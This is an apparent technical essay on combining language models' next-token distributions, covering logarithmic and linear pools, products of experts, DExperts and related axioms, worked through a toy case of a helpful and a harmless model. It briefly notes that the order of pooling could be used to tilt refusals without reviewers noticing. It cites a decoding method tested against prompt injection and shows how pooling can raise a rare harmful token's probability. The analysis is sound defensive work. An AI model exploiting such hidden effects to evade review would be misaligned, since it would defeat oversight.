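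The weak point of these theorems is the condition that the pool work outcome by outcome, which Faria and Smith call strong and rather arbitrary. Dietrich and List explain that without this condition, a pool can satisfy both external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation while its weights vary with the components' distributions. The weights only have to stay the same when a shared update can turn one set of distributions into another.

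This leaves room for a range of pooling rules. A shared L multiplies Model A's and Model B's probabilities for a token by the same number, so it shifts the logarithm of their ratio by the same amount for every token. In the toy case, the gap between the highest and lowest of these log ratios is 7.1 both before and after the harm scores are applied, so a rule could base its weights on that gap without breaking the axiom. Basing them on the overlap Z would break it, because Z rises from 0.52 to 0.68. Dietrich and List conclude that the extra axioms that would restore uniqueness are technical and "arguably not independently compelling".

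Dietrich (2019) found a better set of axioms. The theorem allows components and likelihoods to be zero for some outcomes, as long as at least one outcome remains possible for every component. Besides external Bayesianity, it requires only that the pool vary continuously with the components and be uniform when every component is uniform. The only pooling rules that satisfy these axioms are logarithmic pools with fixed, non-negative weights that sum to one.

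Allowing zeros matters because evidence can then eliminate every token except two. Updating the pool on such evidence leaves the odds between the two remaining tokens unchanged, so these odds must match what the rule gives when it pools only the two-token distributions. They therefore cannot depend on the probabilities the components assign to other tokens, which rules out a weight based on the whole pattern of disagreement.

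Dietrich's two additions seem much easier to accept than the older condition, so the 2014 verdict now looks too pessimistic. But the theorem requires the rule to handle hard evidence, so a developer who uses only positive scores could adopt one of the rules with varying weights and get the same result whether they pool or update first.

### Why the order should not matter

The traditional defence of external Bayesianity is that it guards against manipulation. Faria and Smith recall Raiffa's 1968 illustration, in which people try to gain influence over a consensus by insisting that the group pool its opinions before an experiment's result is known. Dietrich and List note that anyone who controls when a relevant fact comes out has the same opportunity. They add that this person may mean well, but someone would still have to decide whether pooling before or after the fact is known gives the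 better result. In the toy case, an engineer who prefers refusals could get them from the linear pool by moving the classifier to the end of the program. A reviewer who checked the weights and the classifier's scores would find them unchanged.

Dietrich also adapts a betting argument that Russell and colleagues made in 2015. To apply it here, we can treat the three tokens as events to forecast and offer a bet that pays 1 if "Sorry" occurs and is void unless the evidence L arrives. Before the evidence arrives, a group that uses the linear pool values this bet at 0.53, the figure for pooling first. After the evidence arrives and the members update, the group values it at 0.38. A bookmaker can sell the bet at the first price and buy it back at the second, gaining 0.15 whenever the evidence arrives and losing nothing otherwise. This is a serious problem for a forecasting panel, but it matters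 little for a decoder, because nobody will trade at the decoder's probabilities.

External Bayesianity also has a practical benefit. Faria and Smith cite Genest's observation that the members of an externally Bayesian group need not meet again after the data come in. Similarly, in decoding, a developer can store the pooled next-token distributions for a set of test prompts and try new harm scores on them at the same positions without rerunning the component models. With a linear pool that scores each model first, the developer would have to store every component's distribution separately.

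### A defence from full Bayesian updating

These arguments all concern consistency, but a consistent rule can still make poor use of what its components know. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) compares pooling with what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from everyone's reports. The agents share a prior that gives every state of the world positive probability. Each agent privately learns a true fact that rules out some states, updates on it and announces the full resulting distribution. Everyone knows which facts each agent could have learned, so each announcement reveals the fact behind it. The ideal response is to update the common prior on all the facts together.

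One of their examples has four equally likely states. The first agent learns that the fourth state is false and reports (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The second learns that the truth is either the first state or the fourth and reports (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). Together, their information identifies the first state with certainty, and the logarithmic pool gives it a probability of 1. The linear pool with equal weights gives it 5/12 and spreads the other 7/12 over states that one agent or the other knows to be false.

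Baccelli and Stewart prove that this holds in general. In their setting, logarithmic pooling is the only pooling rule that always matches the ideal answer. The linear pool matches it only if all the agents learned the same fact. The logarithmic pool's weights make no difference if they are positive and sum to one. Any state that at least one agent has excluded gets probability zero in the pool. On the remaining states, all the reports are proportional to the common prior, so their weighted geometric average is too.

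The theorem applies only in a narrow setting, though. The common prior can be relaxed a little, but the reports must still be proportional to one another on the states that everyone considers possible. Model A and Model B give all three tokens a positive probability and rank them quite differently, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It also assumes facts that rule states out completely. Private evidence that only makes some states less likely would need to count in full for each agent, but weights that sum to one dilute it. The result is a good reason to use logarithmic pooling for agents who have ruled out different possibilities, but it gives little guidance on models trained towards different goals.

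### Evidence about the components

The most serious objection is that evidence about the outcomes can also be evidence about the experts. If one forecaster expected an observation and another thought it nearly impossible, the group has learned something about both, which fixed weights don't reflect. Faria and Smith attribute a version of this complaint to Lindley, who in 1985 found it perverse that a group had to agree on its weights in advance.

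Linear pooling takes such evidence into account automatically if the pooling comes before the update. Suppose exactly one of two forecasters has the right model, each is equally likely to be right, and an observation had probability 0.37 under the first model and 0.98 under the second. Bayes' rule then raises the second forecaster's probability of being right from 0.5 to 0.73. The same shift occurred in the toy case when the harm scores came after pooling. So in this situation it is correct to pool first, and a mistake to update the forecasters separately without changing the weights. Dietrich writes that, within the Bayesian paradigm, failing the axiom is "a death penalty for the averaging rule". That seems too harsh, because the linear pool fails the axiom only if its weights stay fixed, and on this interpretation they should change.

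If a developer shifts weight toward the model that fits the evidence better, the logarithmic pool loses external Bayesianity for that update. For example, if the developer applies the harm scores to both models and then changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, the pool gives "Sure" 0.01, "Sorry" 0.48 and "Generally" 0.51. With the original weights, "Sorry" had 0.29 whether the scores were applied before or after pooling.

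Letting the weights vary with the components' distributions doesn't help here. To satisfy the axiom, the weights must stay the same after a shared update, but that is when credibility would require them to change. Such weights do address the milder complaint that a single set of weights cannot suit every pattern of opinion. Roche's generalised pool addresses a similar complaint by letting the weights differ between outcomes. It compares each outcome with a fixed reference outcome and satisfies the axiom if the weights sum to one for every outcome other than the reference. With "Generally" as the reference, a developer could give Model B a weight of 0.8 for "Sure" and 0.5 for "Sorry", which produces probabilities of 0.09, 0.27 and 0.64 before any harm score. However, the choice of reference affects the result, and there is no obvious reason to choose one token over another.

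Faria and Smith respond by keeping the axiom for each update but letting the weights change as a record of past performance builds up. They also restrict the axiom to groups that agree on which variables depend on which. Such a group can pool each variable's distribution separately, given the variables it depends on, with different weights for different variables. The weights for one variable may also depend on the values of earlier ones.

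Text has this structure because each token depends on those before it. A decoder can give the harmlessness model more weight at the start of a reply, or adjust the weights according to the text so far, and still satisfy the axiom at each step. It only has to set the weights for a step before applying that step's scores.

The credibility objection is also much weaker for filters than for forecasts. The classifier's score of 0.1 for "Sure" expresses the developer's policy, not an observation that Model B predicted and Model A missed, so agreeing with it does not make Model B a better judge of anything else. A developer who wants harmlessness to count for more after adding a classifier can raise the weight explicitly. It would be odd for the weight to rise because of where the classifier sits in the program.

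### Reading the evidence alike

External Bayesianity also assumes that every component multiplies its probabilities by the same L. Dietrich describes a strict Bayesian view on which this almost never happens, because even two people who see the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles and so learn slightly different things. The differences between language models are far larger. When a program adds the same sentence to two models' prompts, generally no single L describes how both models' probabilities change.

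When the readings differ, each component i of a logarithmic pool multiplies its probabilities by its own Lᵢ. The same proof, with one change, shows that the result is the original pool updated on the weighted geometric average of the Lᵢ. For example, two equally weighted models whose classifiers give "Sure" scores of 0.1 and 0.4 behave like a pool with one shared classifier that gives it 0.2. If the developer applies a filter from outside, L is the same for every component by construction.

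Another worry is that evidence often arrives without a likelihood function. After a glimpse in bad light, someone may simply think that an event is now 70% likely. Jeffrey conditioning handles such cases. The person assigns new probabilities to a few mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility, and keeps the relative probabilities within each event unchanged. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, writes the rule as q(A) = Σ μ_E·p(A|E), where μ_E is the new probability of E.

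Whether pooling commutes with Jeffrey conditioning depends on what the components share. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, proves that a pooling rule for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning when ratios of new to old odds describe the evidence. The equivalence does not hold if the components share new probabilities instead. The ratios of new to old odds isolate what the evidence contributed, whereas new probabilities also reflect prior beliefs.

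The difference matters for safety rules. "Cut the odds of 'Sure' tenfold" changes ratios, as the harm scores do in the toy case, and has the same effect. The logarithmic pool gives "Sure" a probability of 0.03 whether the rule is applied before or after pooling. "Set the probability of 'Sure' to 5%" sets a new probability, and here the order changes the result. If the rule is applied after pooling, "Sure" gets exactly 5%. If it is applied to each model first, the models still assign different probabilities to the other two tokens, and renormalising the pool raises "Sure" to 6.7%. A developer who needs an exact limit on a token should therefore impose it after pooling.

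## Products of experts and independent evidence

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that every component receives. But components often have evidence that the others lack, and a pool whose weights sum to one counts only part of it. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities without weights, so it counts each component's evidence in full. However, it also counts whatever the components have in common once per component, and language models tuned from the same base model have a great deal in common.

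### Hinton's product

With every exponent equal to one, the rule is

P(x) = p₁(x) · … · pₙ(x) / Σ p₁(y) · … · pₙ(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. Hinton proposed it in 1999 because mixtures cope badly with data that must satisfy many conditions at once. A picture of a face takes about 35 numbers to specify, covering such things as pose, expression and lighting. Mixing makes distributions vaguer, so a mixture can be precise about all 35 only if its components already are. In a product, each expert can be precise about a few of them and vague about the rest. The same idea applies to sentences. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, imagines one expert that makes the tenses agree and another that prefers to put size adjectives before colour adjectives, each enforcing a "nugget of linguistic knowledge".

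A simple but slow way to sample from a product is to draw an outcome from each expert independently, redrawing from all of them until the outcomes match. In the toy case, Model A (helpful) and Model B (harmless) would draw the same token in about 11% of attempts. Of those matches, 13% would be "Sure", 13% "Sorry" and 74% "Generally", which are the product's probabilities. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) interprets the product of finished language models in the same way.

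The logarithmic pool with equal weights gave "Generally" a probability of only 0.54. A plain product of n models is that pool raised to the n-th power and renormalised, so it ranks the tokens in the same order but exaggerates the differences between them. Greedy decoding therefore produces the same text under both rules. The choice matters when a program samples at random, or when it adds something else to the logits, such as a harm score.

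### Why joint training matters

Hinton did not intend the formula for models that already work on their own. To fit a product to an observed outcome d, training adjusts the parameters θᵢ of each expert in the direction

∂log P(d)/∂θᵢ = ∂log pᵢ(d)/∂θᵢ − Σ P(y)·∂log pᵢ(y)/∂θᵢ

The first term raises the expert's probability for the observed outcome. The second lowers its probability for outcomes that the whole product makes likely. Training therefore barely penalizes an expert on tenses for giving high probability to sentences with garbled word order, as long as another expert makes them improbable. An expert trained alone would have to learn to give those sentences low probability itself.

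The second term is hard to calculate because computing it requires samples from the product. Hinton's 2002 method, contrastive divergence, replaces these samples with slightly altered versions of the real data, which take only one short round of sampling to produce.

Joint training also determines how sharp each expert should be, so the exponents can stay at one. Hinton considered giving each expert an adjustable exponent but decided against it, partly because this makes the experts' hidden variables harder to infer. When experts are trained separately, both papers specify that their distributions must first be raised to a fractional power. In 1999 Hinton thought separate training was an efficient way to start, but by 2002 simulations had shown that it was far more likely to end in a poor solution than starting with vague, random experts.

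Hinton notes that research on logarithmic pools looked for the best weights for existing models, whereas the models in a product of experts are trained together. A developer who multiplies finished language models with exponents of one is therefore using the product-of-experts formula without the joint training that justifies it.

Suppose Model A's probabilities exactly match how often each token should occur, and the developer multiplies two copies of it. The product gives "Sure" 0.86 instead of 0.70, and "Sorry" 0.0007 instead of 0.02. It is overconfident, with a divergence of 0.12 from the true distribution. The log loss of a product is the sum of the components' losses, each multiplied by its exponent, plus log Z. Exponents of one therefore add the losses instead of averaging them, and log Z may not offset the increase. For this reason, *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression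 via Weighted Product of Experts* keeps the sum of its weights at one, although it calls its method a product of experts.

### Evidence that only one component has

There is nonetheless a good argument for multiplying finished distributions, and it comes from Dietrich and List. Their axiom of individualwise Bayesianity requires that evidence given to one component before pooling have the same effect as the same evidence given to the pool afterwards:

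T(p₁, …, pᵢᴸ, …, pₙ) = T(p₁, …, pₙ)ᴸ

for every component i and every likelihood function L. They prove that, when all probabilities are positive, the only rules that satisfy it are the multiplicative pools,

P(x) ∝ c(x) · p₁(x) · … · pₙ(x)

where c is a fixed distribution that they call the calibrating function.

Multiplicative pools satisfy the axiom. Updating component i multiplies pᵢ by L, so L enters the product exactly once, just as it does when we update the pool. To prove the converse, that any pool satisfying the axiom is multiplicative, let c be the pool of n uniform distributions. Updating a uniform distribution with p₁ as the likelihood function gives p₁ itself. By the axiom, replacing the first uniform component with p₁ must therefore change the pool from c to c·p₁, up to renormalisation. Replacing the second with p₂ gives c·p₁·p₂, and replacing all n gives c·p₁·p₂⋯pₙ.

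The theorem does not assume continuity or anything about what happens when the components agree. Individualwise Bayesianity is enough on its own because it determines a rule's response to any change in any single component, whereas external Bayesianity restricts the response when all the components change together.

In the toy case, the harm scores cut the odds of "Sure" tenfold. If only Model B has the classifier, the plain product gives "Sure" a probability of 0.015, the same as if the program had applied the scores to the product. If both models have it, the odds fall a hundredfold and the probability is 0.0015. This hundredfold reduction is correct if the two models used independent evidence of harm, but wrong if they ran the same classifier.

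### Choosing the calibrating distribution

Hinton's product is the special case in which c is uniform. Dietrich and List obtain this case by also requiring that uniform components produce a uniform pool. They find this requirement plausible only if the components share no background information.

Suppose that they do share some, in the form of a common prior p, and that nobody has learned anything else. Every component then reports p, and the pool should be p too. The formula gives c·pⁿ, so c must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. Substituting this into the multiplicative pool gives

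P(x) ∝ p₁(x) · … · pₙ(x) / p(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = p(x) · [p₁(x)/p(x)] · … · [pₙ(x)/p(x)]

The prior counts once, and each ratio contributes what one component has learned since.

*DeLS-Spec* (2026) derives the two-component version from Bayes' theorem. One component predicts a token from a long context and the other from a short one. The exact prediction from both contexts is proportional to the product of the two predictions, divided by the token's prior probability and multiplied by a correction for dependence. No correction is needed if the contexts are independent given the token, as the multiplicative pool assumes.

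Dividing by the prior can change the result substantially. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all put the probability of high greenhouse gas concentrations at 0.9. If each expert reached that figure from a much lower prior on the basis of private information, the panel's probability should be above 0.9, because the panel has more information than any one member. With three experts and a prior of 0.5, the formula gives 0.999. But if the prior was 0.95, each expert has found a separate reason for doubt, and the formula gives 0.67. A plain product gives 0.999 in both cases.

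If the priors differ, Dietrich and List suggest first combining them into a group prior with an equal-weight logarithmic pool, since the priors rest on shared background. Their full rule averages the logarithms of the priors, then multiplies in what each expert learned alone. They concede that it requires knowing everyone's prior. This is often unrealistic for a panel of people, but a developer who tunes several language models from one base model already has their prior, which is the base model.

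### Shared, private and partly shared information

The choice of rule therefore depends on where the experts' information came from, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone. If all the experts have studied the same data and differ only in how they interpret it, a logarithmic pool is appropriate, because multiplying would count the same data n times. If each expert has separate data, multiplying is appropriate, and the plain product's failure of external Bayesianity is not a defect. When n experts each receive a different report that happens to have the same likelihood function L, the group has n reports, and Lⁿ is the right update.

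Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Dietrich and List mention two complications, information that only some members share and private information that is correlated. In either case neither simple rule is correct. For correlated reports, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a classic formula. If k reports have normally distributed errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the reports are worth

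k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half. In a pool, this amounts to giving each report an exponent of 1/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The exponent is one for independent reports, which gives the plain product, and 1/k for perfectly correlated ones, which gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool. Next-token probabilities are not normal errors, so the formula won't supply exact exponents for a decoder. It does suggest that the sum of the exponents should fall somewhere between one and the number of components, depending on how much they overlap.

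Guarding against double counting also has a drawback. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports about a yes/no fact, three from each of two sources, with each report correct 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on one another, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source deserved three times the weight of a single report if they were independent, 1.7 times the weight at a dependence of 0.3, and no extra weight if they were copies.

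The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and the mean squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction increased the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies. These models were weighing reports in a prompt rather than pooling distributions, but a developer choosing exponents faces the same trade-off.

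### Models tuned from one reference model

Models tuned from the same base model p₀, usually called the reference model, are a mixed case with a convenient structure. With perfect tuning on a reward rᵢ with penalty λ, each is proportional to p₀(y)·exp(rᵢ(y)/λ). Multiplying n of them gives

p₁(y) · … · pₙ(y) ∝ p₀(y)ⁿ · exp( (r₁(y) + … + rₙ(y)) / λ )

The rewards add up as intended, but the reference model p₀ is raised to the nth power. If p₀ makes one reply twice as likely as another, a product of five tuned models gives odds of 32 to 1 before counting any reward. With weights that sum to one, p₀ counts only once, because its exponent is the sum of the weights.

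For exponents with any other sum, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the correction:

P(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 − Σwᵢ) · p₁(y)^w₁ · … · pₙ(y)^wₙ

When every exponent is one, this divides the product by p₀ⁿ⁻¹. This correction matches Dietrich and List's calibrating distribution, with the reference model as the shared prior and exp(rᵢ/λ) in place of private evidence. The match is only algebraic, since a reward isn't evidence that a reply is true, but in both cases the shared part should be counted only once.

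Suppose that in the toy case the reference model gave "Sure" and "Sorry" 0.20 each and "Generally" 0.60.

| Token | Reference | Plain product | Product divided by reference | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| "Generally" | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Each tuned model lowers the probability of "Generally" from 0.60 to 0.28, but the plain product gives it 0.74, more than it had before tuning. Much of its lead comes from counting the reference model's preference twice, so someone who looks only at the product could mistake "Generally" for a compromise between the two objectives.

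The last two columns differ only in strength. The corrected product adds the rewards and the logarithmic pool averages them, so for n models the corrected product is equivalent to the logarithmic pool with a penalty n times smaller. Both count the reference model correctly, and the right strength depends on what the developer wants the combined reward to be.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the formula by tuning small Qwen3 models on separate rewards, combining them token by token, and comparing the result with a model trained directly on the combined reward. On three mathematics targets that mixed correctness with response length, the combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single model could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

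The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less exact. On all three mixtures of the two rewards, the combination was closer to the trained model than the reference was, but its median divergence was still 58% of the reference's. The formula also reproduced distributions poorly when the components had learned from fixed pairs of responses instead of their own output. The combination was then closer than the reference for only 13 of 32 targets, though it earned a similar reward to the trained model. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures, which matter more for safety than the average reward.

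In their experiments, the training recipe for one group of rewards ignored the reward's scale, so a model trained on a mixture of rewards moved about as far from the reference as a model trained on one reward. Averaging the separate models' changes produced a smaller move, because weakly correlated changes partly cancel. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore scaled the average up to about the size of a typical single change, and the combination then recovered between 83% and 100% of the trained models' gain in reward. With n equally large, uncorrelated changes and equal weights, the scaling factor would be √n, compared with 1 for the logarithmic pool and n for the fully corrected product.

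### Dividing by an anti-expert

Dividing by the reference model already uses a negative exponent. DExperts, the detoxification method from 2021, uses one for a different purpose, to push the text away from an unwanted model:

P(x) ∝ p(x) · ( p⁺(x) / p⁻(x) )^α

Here p is the base model, p⁺ the expert and p⁻ the anti-expert. The exponents sum to one for any α, so shared evidence still counts once.

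The ratio also cancels whatever the expert and the anti-expert share. Both learned from online comments, so the general style of such comments largely drops out and the difference in toxicity remains. This contrast accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity. Liu and colleagues found that the large non-toxic expert on its own still produced at least one toxic continuation for 46% of the prompts, against 52% for the untuned GPT-2. Adding the base model and a large anti-expert lowered the figure to 13%.

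Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with the base model. The exponents become 1 + α for the base model and −α for the anti-expert, or 3 and −2 at their α of 2. Toxicity rose to 19%, perplexity rose from 32 to 52, and the text became less varied. They attribute the loss to a less effective contrast, which seems right because dividing by the anti-expert now penalises ordinary features of online comments as well as toxic ones.

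The same formula has other uses. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) applies it to unlearning, using the ratio of two auxiliary models' probabilities to steer a model towards the behaviour of one retrained without certain data. Where the auxiliaries assign a token similar probabilities, the base model's probability for it hardly changes. *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning by adding the logits of a small model that reasons briefly and subtracting those of a verbose one. Shi and colleagues' method for combining tuned models allows negative weights as long as the weights sum to one, so it can optimise for the opposite of a reward.

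Dividing by the anti-expert's probability can make an implausible token very likely. When a component with a negative exponent lowers its probability for a token, that token's odds in the result rise, without any upper limit. This cannot happen with non-negative exponents. For example, the base model and the expert might both give a nonsense token a probability of one in a million, while the anti-expert, for no particular reason, gives it one in ten billion. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is then 10,000, and with α = 2 this multiplies the token's probability by 100 million before normalization. If the expert and the anti-expert assign the same probabilities to all other tokens, the nonsense token ends up with 99% of the probability.

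Such differences are common in the unreliable tail of the distribution. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts the same model under a positive and a negative prompt, describes the problem and guards against it by keeping only tokens whose probability under the positive prompt is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The original DExperts method similarly cuts the base model's distribution down to its most probable tokens before bringing in the other two models, so they cannot reintroduce a token from the tail.

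These safeguards limit which tokens can be inflated, but not by how much. A token that passes the cut with a base probability of 0.05 can still dominate if the anti-expert gives it a probability near zero. The cut can also remove the token that the developer wanted. Liu and colleagues kept the smallest set of tokens that covered 90% of the base model's probability. If Model A were the base model in the toy case, that set would contain "Sure" and "Generally", which have a combined probability of 0.98, and exclude "Sorry". No expert could then make the reply begin with a refusal, however large α was. This hardly matters when detoxifying ordinary prose, which can usually continue in many harmless ways, but it matters a good deal when the base model is very likely to comply with a risky request.

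A smaller problem is that raw logits contain arbitrary constants, which cancel only if the program treats every token in the same way. *DoubtLess* resets two control tokens, the end of reasoning and the end of the text, to their original logits after combining the models, so the constants don't cancel for those two. In a check on six mathematics problems, this changed their odds against the other tokens by a factor of between 0.54 and 3.58 at 90% of positions. The effect on the length of the reasoning was only about 1%, but a developer who singles out a refusal token in this way could avoid the problem by normalising the logits first.

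### Reading one model as a product

Some researchers apply the same algebra inside a single language model. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the attention heads, parallel parts of a network whose contributions to the logits add up. The heads therefore form a product of experts in which each has an exponent of one, so the exponents sum to the number of heads. The arguments for external Bayesianity don't support such exponents. That is not a serious objection here, because training adjusts all the heads together, as in Hinton's original scheme, and can make each as sharp or as vague as the combined distribution requires.

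Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, propose a decomposition by task. In September 2024, GPT-4o, asked to write the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, left out 13 but included 26. The intended task was competing with a distractor task, which was to continue a very familiar sequence. Douglas and colleagues model the output p_M as

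p_M(x) ∝ p_C(x)^γ · p_L(x)^(1 − γ)

where p_C carries out the intended task, p_L follows the distractor, and γ lies between 0 and 1. They call this a product of experts, although with these exponents it is a logarithmic pool. Solving for the intended task gives

p_C(x) ∝ p_M(x)^(1 + α) · p_L(x)^(−α),  with α = (1 − γ)/γ

These are the same exponents as in DExperts, but the method uses no separate expert. To approximate p_L, Douglas and colleagues run the same model on the prompt with the task description removed. They tested the method on eleven models and four sets of tasks, one of which involved prompt injection, where the text to be processed contains its own instructions. The method beat the unmodified model in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task set, and the median gain in the share of tasks completed was 40 percentage points.

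This is good evidence that the contrast is useful, but much weaker evidence that the model contains two experts. For any positive p_M and p_L and any γ above zero, the second equation produces some distribution p_C that makes the first one true, so the decomposition always exists. The further claim that the recovered p_C does the intended task better could be false, and Douglas and colleagues tested it directly. The caution about inferring real experts from a decomposition also applies to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which treats a model's output at each step as a logarithmic pool of internal subagents.

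Recovery is least reliable when the distractor dominates the mixture, which is also when it would help most. If the intended task has a weight of only 0.2, the formula gives an α of 4, and any error in the model's log-probabilities grows fivefold. Douglas and colleagues warn that setting α too high can severely impair performance for this reason.

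## Unanimity: what the pool keeps when the models agree

A plain product of two identical models is sharper than either, while a logarithmic pool of them is the same model again. Models tuned for different goals rarely agree completely, but they often agree on narrower points, such as which of two tokens is likelier or how improbable a particular token is. The logarithmic pool preserves agreement about rankings and ratios but not about a single token's probability, so it can frequently produce a token that has a low probability under every model.

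### Rankings

The table shows which kinds of agreement four rules keep. DExperts stands for any rule whose exponents sum to one but include at least one negative value.

| Agreement among the components | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distributions are identical | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| Token a is likelier than token b | kept | kept | kept | can be lost |
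| One probability ratio is larger than another | can be lost | kept | kept | can be lost |
| A token has a certain probability | kept | can be lost | can be lost | can be lost |

If every component is the same distribution p, the weighted geometric average is p(x) raised to the sum of the weights, which is p(x) because the weights sum to one. Unanimity, the requirement that a pool preserve a shared opinion, is wrong for experts who reached that opinion from separate private evidence, although Pennock and Wellman (1999) call it "seemingly incontrovertible" in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*.

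Logarithmic pooling preserves a ranking that all the models share, because it averages their log-odds. If every model makes a more likely than b, all the log-odds are positive, and so is their average. A negative exponent can reverse a shared ranking. Suppose the base model and the expert in DExperts both give a 0.5 and b 0.4, while the anti-expert gives them 0.8 and 0.1. All three make a more likely than b, but with α = 2 the combined odds of a against b are only about 0.03. This reversal is intended, since the anti-expert's odds for a are much higher than those of the other two models.

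Even a ranking that all the tuned models share may not reflect the objectives they were tuned on. Suppose the reference model gives odds of 4 to 1 for a over b, and tuning on two different rewards lowers these odds to 1.5 to 1 in both models. Both rewards are higher for b, but the logarithmic pool still gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for a. The product of the two tuned models divided by the reference model, which adds the rewards at full strength, gives odds of 0.56 to 1, so it ranks b first. A developer who wants the pool to preserve what the objectives agree on should therefore compare the tuned models with their reference, rather than look at their rankings alone.

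The guarantee also covers only single tokens. Carvalho and colleagues describe it informally in terms of events, but an event can contain several outcomes. In the toy case, both models give "Sure" and "Sorry" a combined probability of 0.72 and "Generally" 0.28, but the logarithmic pool gives the pair 0.46 and "Generally" 0.54.

### Ratios

Genest, Weerahandi and Zidek (1984) proposed a stronger requirement, relative propensity consistency. Carvalho and colleagues state it by comparing two situations, each with a set of components and a pair of tokens, a and b. If every component's ratio of a's probability to b's is at least as large in one situation as in the other, the pool's ratio must be too. The situations can involve different tokens under the same models, or the same tokens before and after a developer changes the models.

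The logarithmic pool passes because its ratio for any two tokens is the weighted geometric average of the models' ratios. If every model's ratio is at least as large for one pair of tokens as for another, the pool's ratio is too. The linear pool fails in the toy case. The ratio of "Generally" to "Sorry" is 14 in Model A (helpful) and 0.4 in Model B (harmless), while the ratio of "Sure" to "Generally" is 2.5 in Model A and 0.07 in Model B. The first ratio is larger in both models, but the linear pool reverses the order, with 0.78 for "Generally" to "Sorry" and 1.29 for "Sure" to "Generally".

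This failure could mislead a developer who is trying to make a system more cautious. Suppose Model A stays the same, but further tuning changes Model B's probabilities from 0.02 to 0.005 for "Sure", from 0.70 to 0.20 for "Sorry" and from 0.28 to 0.795 for "Generally". Model B's odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" rise from 35 to 40, but the linear pool's odds fall from 1 to 0.31, because Model B now puts most of its probability on "Generally" and has less influence on the balance between the other two tokens. The logarithmic pool's odds rise slightly, from 1 to 1.07.

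Pennock and Wellman describe a weaker condition that both pools satisfy, which is that the ratio of two outcomes' pooled probabilities must not depend on the probabilities of any other outcomes. In the linear pool, though, this ratio depends on how much probability each component gives the two outcomes, not only on the components' ratios.

With three or more outcomes and some mild conditions, relative propensity consistency leads to the logarithmic form. If every component's ratio is the same in two situations, the requirement applies in both directions, so the pool's ratio must be the same too. The pooled ratio is therefore a function G of the components' ratios. For three tokens a, b and c, the ratio of a to c equals the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, in each component and in the pool. If r and s are the lists of component ratios for the two steps, then

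G(r·s) = G(r)·G(s)

where r·s multiplies the lists entry by entry. The only functions that satisfy this and never decrease are products of non-negative powers. With two outcomes there is no intermediate token to impose this constraint, and the linear pool passes as well.

These powers can have any sum, so the plain product also passes. An earlier version of the paper by Carvalho and colleagues gives a slightly more general form, with an extra fixed factor for each outcome. Requiring the pool to leave identical distributions unchanged removes that factor and makes the powers sum to one, so the two requirements together give exactly the logarithmic pool. Genest, in *Towards a consensus of opinion*, also characterises the pool through betting odds, which are ratios of this kind.

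### The probability of a single token

In the toy case, renormalisation raises the probability of "Generally" from 0.28 in both models to 0.54 in the logarithmic pool. If every component gives a token the same probability p, the weighted geometric average for that token is also p, and the pool gives it p/Z. Because the overlap Z is at most one, the pooled probability is never below p, and it is above p unless the components are identical.

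The linear pool preserves a probability that the models agree on. Evans and Guo (2022) defend it on similar grounds in *Combining Evidence*, showing that it also preserves a consensus about the evidence and that other rules do not. A small extension of the toy case illustrates this failure, if evidence for an outcome means information that raises its probability.

We add a fourth token, "Consider", give it probability 0.10 in both models, and scale their other probabilities down to fit. A shared filter then scores "Consider" 0.5, "Generally" 1, and "Sure" and "Sorry" 0.25 each. The filter raises the probability of "Consider" to 0.108 in both models and in the linear pool, but lowers it from 0.177 to 0.141 in the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool gives much more probability to "Generally", and the filter's higher score for that token reduces the share left for "Consider". External Bayesianity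 still holds, because the logarithmic pool gives 0.141 whether the program applies the filter before or after pooling. A developer who checked the filter's effect on each model separately would still misjudge its effect on the logarithmic pool.

### How a rare harmful token becomes common

Suppose a risky request has three possible first tokens, and the third is harmful. The helpful model gives them probabilities of 0.9989, 0.0001 and 0.001, and the harmless model gives them 0.0001, 0.9989 and 0.001. The models disagree about the first two tokens but agree that the harmful token has a probability of one in a thousand.

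With equal weights, the geometric averages are about 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001. They sum to 0.021, and dividing by this sum gives the harmful token a probability of about 4.8%. In a thousand replies, the logarithmic pool would produce it about 48 times, while either model alone or the linear pool would produce it about once.

A general bound follows from the definition. If every component gives token x a probability of at most ε, the weighted geometric average for x is also at most ε, so

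P(x) ≤ ε / Z

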